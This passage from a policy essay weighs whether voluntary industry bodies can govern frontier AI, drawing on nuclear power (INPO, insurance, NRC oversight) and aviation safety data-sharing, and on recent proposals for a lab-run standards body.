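*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws four lessons each from aviation and nuclear power and argues, more hopefully, that voluntary safety initiatives can play an important part in governing AI. Both industries have to prevent rare disasters, so in that respect they resemble AI more closely than cement does.

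However, Simpson and colleagues say joint industry bodies had been key to improving safety in both industries. Studying successes can show how self-regulation works, but not how often it succeeds. The two industries also had advantages that AI companies only partly share.

One was a shared reputation. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators realised that another accident at any plant could ruin all of them. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants, gives operators report cards and relies mostly on peer pressure. Trout considers it an unusually effective case of self-regulation. AI companies plausibly share a reputation too, since a disaster at one would probably turn the public and governments against the others. But nuclear operators mostly sold electricity in separate regions, so they lost little by helping each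 other avoid accidents, whereas AI companies compete for the same customers.

Airlines also had good accident data. ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, says two American programmes that share and analyse safety data have significantly improved safety. According to the National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024), aviation organisations must have a system for staff to report problems voluntarily without punishment. Gizmodo's *Flying is safe thanks to data and cooperation* puts the risk of dying on an airline flight at less than 1 in 98 million, and says AI companies still mostly work on safety individually, after something has gone wrong.

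That is no longer entirely fair, because members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to share information. But *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes that very few details of the agreement are public. The new state laws require companies to report some incidents, but wouldn't have covered the Hugging Face break-in. Companies also have reason to worry that prosecutors could use a frank report against them.

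Insurance also disciplined the nuclear industry. Operators must belong to INPO to get cover from the industry's own mutual insurer, and INPO's inspections affect their premiums. According to Trout, AI insurance so far covers only small and medium-sized product accidents. Trout works for an AI insurer and wants the government to make major developers buy cover for catastrophes. Private insurers probably could not cover the worst cases. Thomas points out that they offer nuclear plants only $500 million of cover, less than for a single airliner. The plant's liability insurance also did not prevent the Three Mile Island accident, though Trout thinks a mutual insurer may be better at getting companies to police each other.

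The biggest difference is the regulator. Nuclear operators grade each other through INPO, but they also need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can revoke it. Khanna (2026), who represents Silicon Valley in Congress, was wrong about nuclear operators when he objected to the Joint Commitment on the grounds that they and airlines aren't allowed to "grade each other". INPO once got a plant owner's top two executives fired by passing damaging information to the commission. The Frontier Model Forum couldn't do anything similar in the United States because, as Thomas notes, it has no legal authority, compulsory membership or government supervision.

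This matters for checking compliance as well as punishing violations. *Beyond Training* (2026) rated 20 technical ways of overseeing AI models under four forms of governance and found self-regulation the weakest. Three of the methods couldn't work at all under self-regulation because they need a trusted outsider to certify the results. The paper accepts that an industry body with accredited laboratories or independent auditors might solve this.

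The nuclear case therefore contradicts the climate record less than it first appears to. INPO had a strong regulator behind it, and Trout cites research suggesting that it kept working partly because operators always feared stricter rules. The accident also led to tougher regulation, so it is hard to say how much of the later improvement in safety was due to INPO.

AI companies may be trying to build a similar body before they have an accident like Three Mile Island. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a standards body that would test advanced models before release, as Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. The talks followed a July proposal by Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, for a body modelled on FINRA. If no law or disaster forced the companies to act, and they still gave such a body the power to block their releases,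 that would be a good reason to prefer the nuclear comparison to the climate one.
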